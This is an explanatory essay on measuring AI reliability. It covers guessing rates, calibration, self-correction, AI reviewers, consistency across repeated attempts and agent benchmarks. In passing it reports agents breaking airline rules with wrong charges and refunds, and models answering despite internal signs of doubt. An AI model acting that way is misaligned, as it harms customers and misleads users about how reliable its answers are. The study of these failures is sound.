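Exam results would not have revealed this difference. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that in October Carbon had the top score on HLE-Diamond, a selection of questions from the expert-level exam Humanity's Last Exam. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the same questions, behind Fable 5.2. Yet when Carbon and Astra could not answer a factual question correctly, one guessed 11% of the time and the other 59%.

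The guessing rate is useful only alongside accuracy. If two models give the same number of wrong answers, the one with more right answers has the higher rate. A model with 80 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 blanks has a rate of 50%, while one with 50 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 blanks has a rate of 20%. A model that gets few questions right can also have a low rate. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone.

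Contamination is less of a worry here than with many exams. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private, and across 86 models the net scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points on average. The firm also includes the results in its overall index of model intelligence, where accuracy counts for 10% and not guessing for 5%, so developers who want a high rank now have some reason to train their models to decline to answer rather than guess.

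### Whether more accurate models are better calibrated

AA-Omniscience records what models do, but not how confident they are. Humanity's Last Exam required models to give a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports the results, though newer models have since overtaken all the models it covers. Its calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, so large gaps count for more. The last column of this table, added for comparison, shows the error a model with the same accuracy would have if it were 100% sure of every answer.

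| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 97% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75% | 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |

Calibration errors fell as accuracy rose, partly because a model that is certain of every answer has a smaller error when it is right more often, even if it is no better at judging its own answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to being certain of every answer. GPT-5 was only slightly more accurate but much less overconfident.

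These numbers probably make the models look worse than they were on ordinary questions, because the organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets a fifth of its 80%-confidence answers wrong, and an exam made up of those failures would make it look very overconfident. Comparing GPT-5's error with the record of Tetlock's political experts would be unfair, because their questions were not selected this way.

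Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied the link between accuracy and calibration on less unusual questions. In more than 650 experiments, they tested freely downloadable models of many sizes on school mathematics, competition mathematics, trivia and hard factual questions. They put each question to a model 50 times, grouped answers that meant the same thing ("Paris" and "It's Paris"), and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, the confidence was 70%.

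Among base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants, accuracy and calibration error were unrelated when the model answered directly. Even small base models were well calibrated. Among overconfident models, calibration error fell as accuracy rose, but by little more than was mathematically unavoidable. Among underconfident models, the error fell only as accuracy approached 100%, and Nakkiran and colleagues are not sure that this pattern is robust.

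Earlier studies found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so the answer may depend on how researchers measure confidence. The models were also much weaker than today's leading ones. Still, the result suggests that exam scores are a poor guide to calibration, since it could vary widely among models with similar scores and be equally good in models with very different ones.

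### Internal and stated confidence

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, calculating a probability for every possible next piece. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives to the option it chooses can serve as its internal confidence. Its stated confidence is what it writes when someone asks how sure it is. The two can differ, and neither necessarily affects what the model does.

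In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain. They gave 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, to four models, including GPT-4o. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all had one. GPT-4o's internal confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second far better than either a question's difficulty or its topic and wording did.

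A correlation doesn't show that confidence influences whether a model answers, so the researchers also intervened in a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. They recorded the network's internal activity on 25 questions where the model was confident and 25 where it was not, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the network's activity on new questions made the model more confident, and subtracting it made the model less confident. The model declined 66.5% of questions at the lowest confidence and 7.0% at the highest, compared with 28.2% without intervention. About two thirds of the effect came from the change in confidence itself, and about a quarter from a change in how much confidence the model needed before it would answer.

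To measure stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its earlier answer and asked it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than internal confidence did. But it helped predict which questions the models would decline, even after accounting for internal confidence, so the two seem to carry partly different information. The comparison does not show which is inherently better calibrated, because the researchers had first adjusted internal confidence to fit the results on 1,000 other questions.

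Users need the model to decline the questions it would get wrong, and GPT-4o did this poorly. Without the option to decline, it got 637 of the 1,000 questions right. With the option, it declined 566, got 300 right and got 134 wrong, so its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 64% to 69%. It gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones, which is an improvement only if a wrong answer does about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good.

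GPT-4o also followed explicit thresholds loosely. When its internal confidence was 80%, it declined to answer about half the time, even when instructed to answer whenever it was more than 46% sure. Gemma hardly reacted to the same instructions until the researchers reworded them. A penalty for wrong answers can therefore reveal how well a model uses its confidence to decide whether to answer, but the model may not act on the penalty just because it is stated.

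### Missing knowledge or a habit of answering

A model that gives a wrong answer instead of declining may have had no internal sign that the answer was doubtful, or it may have had one and answered anyway. The difference matters because a habit of answering despite such a sign should be easier to change than the lack of one.

How closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy seems to depend on how it was trained. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why base models tend to be well calibrated. A model that put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time could predict text better by lowering that figure, so training on text pushes it to do so. Later training, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a marker accepts, has no such effect. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of one small model, Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained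 on example answers were fairly well calibrated, while a version trained further to favour preferred answers over rejected ones was significantly worse.

Training in reasoning can have a similar effect. Ravikumar cites a comparison of two pairs of models in which this training reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. In another study, reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems made models more likely to try to use software tools they did not have. Ravikumar attributes this to the training, which never rewarded the models for declining and so taught them always to produce something.

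Guessing can change quickly between versions of a model while knowledge stays about the same. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a guessing rate of 88% on the original AA-Omniscience. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, guessed less with almost the same accuracy.

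Gemini 4 Carbon also seems to decline mostly questions it would get wrong. It declined or only partly answered about 37 in every 100. The most accurate model in the same comparison, Claude Fable 5.1, got 68% right. If Carbon could not have beaten that score by answering every question, it would have got at most about nine of the 37 right. A model that declined at random would have given up far more right answers, as GPT-4o did.

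There is also evidence that some models don't know when they are likely to be wrong. Researchers can measure discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gemma's internal confidence scored only 0.62, and Kumaran and colleagues found no better sign of correctness in the network's activity just before it answered. Gemma therefore could not reliably decline the questions it would get wrong, however willing it was to decline. By contrast, GPT-4o's confidence scored 0.90 on the questions used for adjustment. Discarding the 57% of its answers with the lowest confidence should have left accuracy far above 69%, so GPT-4o apparently had useful information that it failed to act on.

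Calibration is easier to fix than discrimination. Kumaran and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error to 0.046 by dividing all the raw scores behind its probabilities by 4.1. This makes every probability less extreme but doesn't change which answers the model is more confident in, so it cannot improve discrimination. Ravikumar also cites several projects that reward models during training for declining to answer when they would otherwise be wrong, and credits honesty training with narrowing the gap in models now in use.

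Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models on a related skill, picking random numbers with the frequencies a user asks for. The models' typical error fell by a factor of two to four, even on kinds of distribution absent from the training, though some models became worse at arithmetic. Baldelli and colleagues distinguish this skill from a model's confidence in its own knowledge, so their result is only indirect evidence that training can make that confidence more accurate.

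The difference between the leading models of late 2026 seems to come mostly from habit. Opus 5.5 and Carbon are both highly capable, and it would be surprising if only Carbon had any internal sign of doubt. But nobody has published internal measurements of either model like those Kumaran and colleagues made of Gemma, and a developer can lower a model's guessing rate by making it decline more questions of every kind. Recording how many right answers a model gives up for each wrong one it avoids would help show whether it declines selectively.

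## Whether models find and correct mistakes

A model that declines a question it would get wrong avoids a mistake. Experts also catch mistakes they have already made, as the doctor would if she reconsidered her diagnosis because her patient was still out of breath. An exam shows little about this ability, because a candidate who fixes an error hands in the same answer as one who never made it.

### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

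Suppose a coat costs €80 after a 20% discount, and a pupil works out the original price like this:

1. 20% of €80 is €16.
2. €80 + €16 = €96.

The right answer is €100, because the shop took 20% off the original price, and 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. To correct the solution, someone has to detect that it is wrong, locate the error and repair it. Each step can fail on its own:

- Detection fails if the checker redoes both sums, finds the arithmetic correct and approves €96.
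- Location fails if the checker takes 20% off €96, gets €76.80 and knows that something is wrong, but blames the addition in line 2.
- Repair fails if the checker sees that line 1 should use the original price, but then treats €80 as 20% of that price and gets €400.

Someone can also reach €100 by solving the problem again, without noticing any error. A checker can raise false alarms by rejecting correct solutions, so the number of errors caught means little without the number of false alarms.

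### From failed self-correction to reasoning models

In 2023, several research groups tried having models criticise and then rewrite their own answers. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) summarises the disappointing results that followed. In 2024 Huang and colleagues reported that models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. Tyen and colleagues found that the main obstacle was that models were poor at finding mistakes in a chain of reasoning.

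Developers have since built reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Their training rewards right answers, and their working often includes a "Wait" followed by a second look. Researchers disagree about how much this reflection helps. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and found that reflection mostly confirmed the first answer, so the gains in accuracy came from better first answers. *FoE* (2026) also found that reflection removed very few of the errors in models' reasoning. But a model may correct slips before it reaches its first answer, and those corrections wouldn't appear in a count of changed answers.

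### Having a skill and using it

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to see it, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one version of a question, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the model's reply already begins with "The answer is 3", and the model continues from there. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply has the knowledge to see the error and isn't using it.

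The benchmark contains trivial questions like this one, school mathematics problems with planted errors, and harder problems with errors from real model solutions. Tsui calls the difference between the two positions a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share right with the error in the model's reply ÷ share right with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 freely downloadable models without reasoning training.

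Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of DeepSeek-R1, a related reasoning model. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without the added word. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. The typical training example for ordinary assistants contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while the typical example in two collections written by reasoning models contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained a small model on 5,306 examples from one of these collections, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

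These models therefore had a skill that they rarely used on their own output, much as GPT-4o often answered despite having useful signs of doubt. Clients don't benefit from the skill when a model doesn't use it. An exam that asks candidates to find errors in someone else's text would also overestimate how well such a model checks its own.

Most of the errors behind the 64.5% were planted, so the figure doesn't estimate how often models overlook their mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, so missing knowledge may explain many of the rest. The solutions used to test "Wait" all contained an error, so the figure for it doesn't measure how often the word would lead a model to abandon a right answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance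 Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found a milder problem. Models without reasoning training often recovered from errors planted in their working, although every model except DeepSeek-R1 did clearly worse with the errors than without them.

### Whether weaker models correct more of their errors

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured the steps separately. Li gave three models 500 of the more complex problems from a school mathematics benchmark, collected their wrong solutions and asked each model to judge and correct its own:

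| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected as wrong | Repaired in one attempt | Repaired within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its wrong solutions but repaired 43, so it must have fixed at least 28 without flagging them, presumably by solving the problem again. The detection rates are hard to interpret because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

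Li's main claim is that weaker models corrected more of their errors. In a single attempt the difference could easily be due to chance, since DeepSeek would have matched GPT-3.5's rate by repairing three more solutions. Over three rounds the difference is too large to be chance, but the models were correcting different mistakes. DeepSeek had already solved 94% of the problems, so its 30 failures were probably on unusually hard ones, perhaps including a few with a wrong official answer. GPT-3.5's 168 failures included many that a second try could fix. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's.

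Li proposes much the same explanation, that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. This is plausible, but it does not mean that stronger models are worse at correcting a given error. Testing that would require giving every model the same wrong solutions. Results from three older models on school mathematics can show that high accuracy does not guarantee a high repair rate, but they cannot establish a trend, especially for reasoning models. After one round of repairs, DeepSeek would still have had more problems right than GPT-3.5, 95% compared with about 75%, assuming that neither model changed a correct solution to a wrong one.

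Li also asked each model to locate its errors, then gave it back those answers as hints. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku repaired fewer errors with the hints, probably because many pointed to the wrong step. Li reports that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight.

### Current models as reviewers

Reviewing other people's work is a fairer test of recent models, and researchers have studied it in several fields. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 new papers and also had AI systems review the clean originals. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, traced 1,000 known bugs in open-source software to the changes that had introduced them, then asked AI agents to review those changes. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, recorded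 whether developers acted on the suggestions of commercial review tools. (Two of them work for companies whose tools they compared.) The table shows one strong system from each study:

| Task | Reviewer | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in astrophysics papers | GPT-5.5 | 39% | 3% of the errors it reported in clean papers |
| Planted errors in machine learning papers | GPT-5.5 | 19% | 13% of the errors it reported in clean papers |
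| Known bugs in open-source code | Claude Opus 5 | 28% | Not measured |
| Problems that developers fixed | Cubic | 53% | Developers ignored about 25% of its suggestions |

Models compare well with human reviewers at finding bugs in code. The original reviewers had missed about half of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' collection, and Opus 5 named 64% of these among its first five findings. Its rate for all the bugs was 72%, up from a best of 48% five months earlier. But agents did much worse on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

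Yang and colleagues also recorded where reviews went wrong. Across six leading models, the agent opened the faulty file in 96% of reviews, reported some problem in it in 80%, and correctly identified the bug in 56%. Agents therefore usually found the right file but often misjudged the code in it. They spent only about 8% of their steps running code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because, according to both a code comment and the description of the change, it worked.

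Instructions greatly affected how many errors AI systems found when reviewing scientific papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 29% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and it wrote no programs to check the numbers. With detailed instructions, it wrote 21 programs and found 61%. Results also varied between models given the same one-sentence request. GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%, although both were leading models at the time. Even with detailed instructions, Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have. A system that Zubeldia and colleagues built to read every cited paper found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%.

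Finding mistakes also depends on knowledge. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 18% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning, where Zubeldia and colleagues think the models know the literature better. That supports the modest claim for exams, because a model that knows a field is more likely to notice when someone misstates it. However, the planted errors were all objective, and the study did not test the models' ability to judge whether an experiment was well designed or a result was important.

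Models still make mistakes when they review mathematical proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on competition proofs that experts had graded. The best model scored 87.7%, the average of the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected. A common mistake was to fill in a missing argument and then accept the proof as if its author had included that argument. A set of 12 specialised prompts helped one small model find nearly all of 140 errors, but some of the prompts made it reject up to 37% of correct proofs.

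Giving partial credit is even harder. In Ospanov, Feng and colleagues' *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), models gave scores from 0 to 7 to 48 solutions with planted errors. Agreement between two experts was 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models' agreement with the experts stayed below 0.70, and was at most 0.53 without a marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro's scores were about 1.4 points too high on average. Stronger models released since then may do better.

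False alarms matter most when errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) treats 2% as a realistic share of fabricated references, or 20 in every 1,000. A tool that caught 90% of those but also flagged 10% of the genuine references would give 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so only about 16% of its warnings would be correct. *HALLMARK* also found that some models flag most of the references they check. If a tool flagged half of the genuine references, more than 95% of its warnings would be false, even if it caught every fabricated one.

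### When software does the checking

In mathematics and programming, software can do much of the work of finding mistakes. A proof checker such as Lean reports the first step that fails. A test suite compares a program's results on chosen inputs with the expected ones, which detects an error and often narrows down its location. The model then only has to repair the error, and it can keep trying until the proof or program passes. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI tools for economic theory, argues that verification has to come from a source "the prover cannot satisfy by agreement", and a proof checker meets that condition.

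The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Tests find only the faults they trigger, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a reviewer has to judge any code that tests cannot cover.

When a model succeeds with such a checker, the credit belongs to the combination. Suppose that a model gets 30% of its attempts right. With a perfect checker, everything it delivers is right. Now suppose that it has to judge its own work, and accepts 90% of its right attempts and 20% of its wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

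(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 66%

About a third of the answers the model delivers are now wrong, although it can solve problems as well as before. A run of correct proofs found with Lean's help therefore doesn't show how well a model would check a legal opinion or a treatment plan.

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) argue that tasks with clear right answers can also make self-correction look better than it is. They asked eight leading models, which are now old, to write valid scientific test items, criticise them and revise them. The first attempts averaged about one valid item, revision helped only modestly, and reasoning models had no advantage. There is also some evidence that the habit of correcting carries over between subjects. More than 98% of the examples that reduced the blind spot of Tsui's small model were not about mathematics,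 but most of the test problems were.

Models still have difficulty finding mistakes in law, where no program can check whether an answer is right. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could tell when a citation in a court opinion did not support the text. They caught nearly all citations to the wrong case but did worse when a citation named the right case and pointed to the wrong passage, often because they accepted a passage on the same topic as support. They caught 74% to 93% of medium-difficulty errors and 37% to 61% of the hardest. With stricter instructions, the models caught more of these errors but also rejected more valid citations.

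## Whether correct answers stay correct across repeats and small changes

If a doctor sends the tired man for a colonoscopy on Monday, her colleagues expect her to do the same for a similar patient on Thursday, even if he mentions the stairs before the tiredness. Each exam question appears only once, in one wording. That is usually enough to test a person, because someone who understands why a lack of iron can point to bleeding rarely forgets it within a week. But a language model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong on the next attempt, or after a change of wording that a person would hardly notice.

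### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers describe repeated attempts with two measures. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

For eight attempts, the two measures soon move far apart:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in a row |
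|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | Over 99.99% | 43% |
| 99% | Over 99.99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | Over 99.99% | 99.2% |

A mathematician with a proof checker can throw away failed attempts, so she needs a high pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An airline whose AI system handles refunds needs a high pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because every failure reaches a customer. For the system to have a 90% chance of getting eight refunds in a row right, its success rate must be about 98.7%.

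The formulas assume independent attempts, and real attempts by one model seldom are. Suppose a model always succeeds at 90% of tasks and always fails at the other 10%. Its success rate is again 90%, but so are its pass@8 and pass^8. Users could learn which tasks not to give it, which they couldn't do if failures were independent, because then any task might fail on any attempt.

### Uneven ability

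AI models that can do a hard task often fail at one that looks easier, which people who delegate work usually don't expect. Researchers call this uneven boundary of abilities the "jagged frontier". Kelly and colleagues trace the term to a 2023 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who had management consultants work with GPT-4. The model improved the consultants' work on most tasks, but on one that seemed no harder, consultants who used it were wrong more often than those without it.

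Researchers can study the problem by comparing a model's successes with how hard people think the questions are. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes ReliabilityBench, a test built on the judgements of 189 people in the United States and Britain. The test covers subjects such as simple arithmetic, geography and science, and words each question in 27 ways. Zhou and colleagues created it and published their results in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). The models they tested are now long out of date.

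Rewording exam questions can also lower a model's accuracy. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice test, cut the accuracy of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average. In law and in ethics the loss was 19.8 points. The study attributes much of the loss to familiarity with the original questions, which were probably in the models' training data. That is plausible, but some of the loss may come from the rewriting itself, because a small change of wording can alter what a legal question means. Either way, a model that lost 19.8 points in law after leading lawyers by less than that on the original questions would have fallen behind them on the reworded ones, unless the lawyers' scores dropped too.

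### Easy questions, asked many times

In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google released Humanity's First Exam, whose name plays on Humanity's Last Exam. It contains 544 questions that people find easy. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word is in a picture of a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues took AI mistakes that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions that tested the same abilities. They kept a question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a failure had to look absurd for a system with such strong abilities elsewhere. Each question they kept became the first in a family of four. Faisal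 (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the other three change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the logic.

On a single attempt, the five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. As Faisal explains the main score, a model earns credit for a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly on all four attempts. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

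Since 85.8% is well below 97%, the models may seem to fail at random, but random failure would have produced a far lower score. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 answers right in only

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

of families. The errors must therefore cluster. At the other extreme, a model might get each question either right every time or wrong every time, with its bad questions scattered at random among the families. Its score would then be 0.97⁴, or about 89%. The next table makes the same comparison for GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, using the single-attempt figure that Faisal gives.

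| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Five best models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a single attempt | 97.8% | About 97% |
| Families all right, if every error were independent | 70% | 61% |
| Families all right, if a question always or never failed | 91% | 89% |
| Families all right, as measured | 92.4% | 85.8% |

The measured scores are close to what they would be if the models missed the same questions repeatedly. They would also fit other patterns, such as occasional errors that affect several questions in the same family. The five models did get at least one answer right in every family.

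Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Among these, Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. He also reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image. Visual mistakes can only occur on these, so models gave wrong answers at least about twice as often on questions with images as on those without. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

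Because these failures cluster, users can avoid some of them. A law firm that gives a model only text will see fewer, and one that knows models miscount objects can have a person do the counting. But clustering weakens the common safeguard of asking again or having a second model check the first. If three checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, all three will miss only 0.1%. If they always miss the same errors, all three will miss 10%. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they warn against multiplying failure rates as if the agents were independent. A second doctor's opinion is a better check, at least when the two doctors trained in different places and have seen different patients.

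Every family began with a question that some model had answered wrongly, so the scores almost certainly exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general. One error in four attempts was enough for a question to be selected, which favoured questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. This may have inflated the gap between single attempts and perfect runs. The models that now score highest were not among the five used to select questions, but they come from the same three companies and may share some of the earlier models' weaknesses.

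Even with these limits, the results show that choosing a model by its expert-level score can mean picking the less dependable one for this kind of question. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on HLE-Diamond, but Faisal reports that it got every answer right in 73.7% of families here, nearly 19 points below Astra.

### How people do on the same questions

People also get some of these questions wrong, though reports of such failures often imply that they wouldn't. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each family's starting question correctly, but the raters' average accuracy on one attempt was 90.8%, lower than that of all five leading models.

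Nobody seems to have tested people on all 16 answers in a family, but the raters' single-attempt score limits how high their family score could have been. No candidate can get a larger share of families entirely right than of answers right. If the raters were no more accurate on the other members of each family, their family score could have been at most 90.8%, compared with Astra's 92.4%. If their mistakes were also independent, it would have been about 21%, close to the 18.6% of the weakest model tested. Their actual score would probably be well between 21% and 90.8%, because people tend to repeat some mistakes and to avoid others once they have understood a question.

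So the exam does not show that the best models are less reliable than people on easy questions. It may understate how reliable people can be, since the raters perhaps had little reason to look carefully at a picture of coffee mugs. Someone counting surgical instruments before closing a wound would take more care, and hospitals have procedures for catching a miscount. Still, people are inconsistent in serious work too, as were the clinicians who did worse than formulas built to imitate them.

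Human experts' mistakes are still easier for others to anticipate than an AI system's. People know from their own experience that a tired colleague may miscount, so they double-check long lists late in the day. They have no similar reason to expect that a system able to prove a theorem might misread a neon sign.

### Agents that act on their answers

A wrong answer about a sign does little harm, but inconsistency matters more in an agent, a system that carries out a task by searching the web, running programs or changing records. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Two of the team, Kapoor and Narayanan, had criticised the use of human exams for AI in 2023.

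They used two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. They ran every task five times. They also borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than a good average, and divided it into four dimensions:

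- Consistency: whether repeated runs of the same task have the same result, take similar steps and cost about the same.
- Robustness: whether the agent still succeeds when someone rewords the instructions, a tool fails or data arrive in another format.
- Predictability: whether the agent's confidence tells users when it will succeed.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

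Their overall score averages the first three. They report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a good average.

The most basic measure of consistency looks only at whether each run succeeded. If p is the share of successful runs on a task,

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

With five runs, a task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that approves a customer's refund in three runs and denies it in two, even though the request and the airline's policy stay the same. Two customers in the same position would get different answers, and the airline might face a legal claim.

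Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in outcome consistency. Suppose both succeed in 60% of their runs. One always completes the same 60% of tasks, so its outcome consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, which with a very large number of runs would give it a score of (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. With only five runs per task, chance would inflate its average score to about 0.23. A company could give the first agent the tasks it can do and keep the rest for its staff, but it could not divide up the work this way with the second.

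An agent that fails at everything also gets a perfect 1, so the measure means little without accuracy. The study found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task and therefore vary more, but some of the smaller models may have failed at the same tasks every time. The study offers a similar explanation for models that were more consistent on harder tasks.

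### Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy

Over the two years the models span, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, where the agent has a fixed set of tools, and hardly at all on GAIA, where it has to navigate the open web.

Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. Consistency and discrimination improved little. Newer agents had therefore become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not much better at telling which tasks they would fail. Rabanser and colleagues think the pattern may reflect what developers train for, though they cannot confirm this from outside the companies.

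Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. This makes their work harder to audit, even when the result is right. But it isn't necessarily evidence against their expertise, since two good lawyers may research the same case in different orders. Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistency is not always desirable, for example in a brainstorming tool, which should not produce the same ideas each time.

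The robustness results were less expected. Nearly all the agents coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error, and when data arrived in a different format, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Rewording hardly affected most of the leading models on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks in τ-bench leave few possible courses of action, so a slight misreading does limited damage, while on the web it can start the agent on a different search and compound the error. If they are right, agents will be most sensitive to wording on open-ended tasks, which are also where people most want an expert.

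The study has several limits. It used only 26 τ-bench tasks, so a single task can change a model's average by nearly four points. Web pages can change between runs, which may explain some of the inconsistency on GAIA. The study used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and other scaffolds might give different results. GPT-4o, now an old model, judged whether agents had broken rules. The researchers also turned off random sampling where they could, which may make some agents look steadier than they are in normal use. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the companies have since released stronger ones.

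### Whether more capable models make the question redundant

Critics of this work may reply that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately, because models will become reliable as they become more capable. A model that is always right is perfectly consistent and can be fully confident in every answer.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a perfect model, but they argue that it tells us little about today's. A simple bound shows how much depends on the distance from perfection. If a model's average accuracy is a, the share of tasks on which it succeeds k times in a row is at least

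1 − k × (1 − a)

however its errors are spread. At 99.9% accuracy, a model must succeed eight times in a row on at least 99.2% of tasks, so a separate test of consistency would add almost nothing. At 90%, the guarantee falls to 20% of tasks. At 65%, there is no guarantee at all, and the model might complete most of the tasks every time or none of them.

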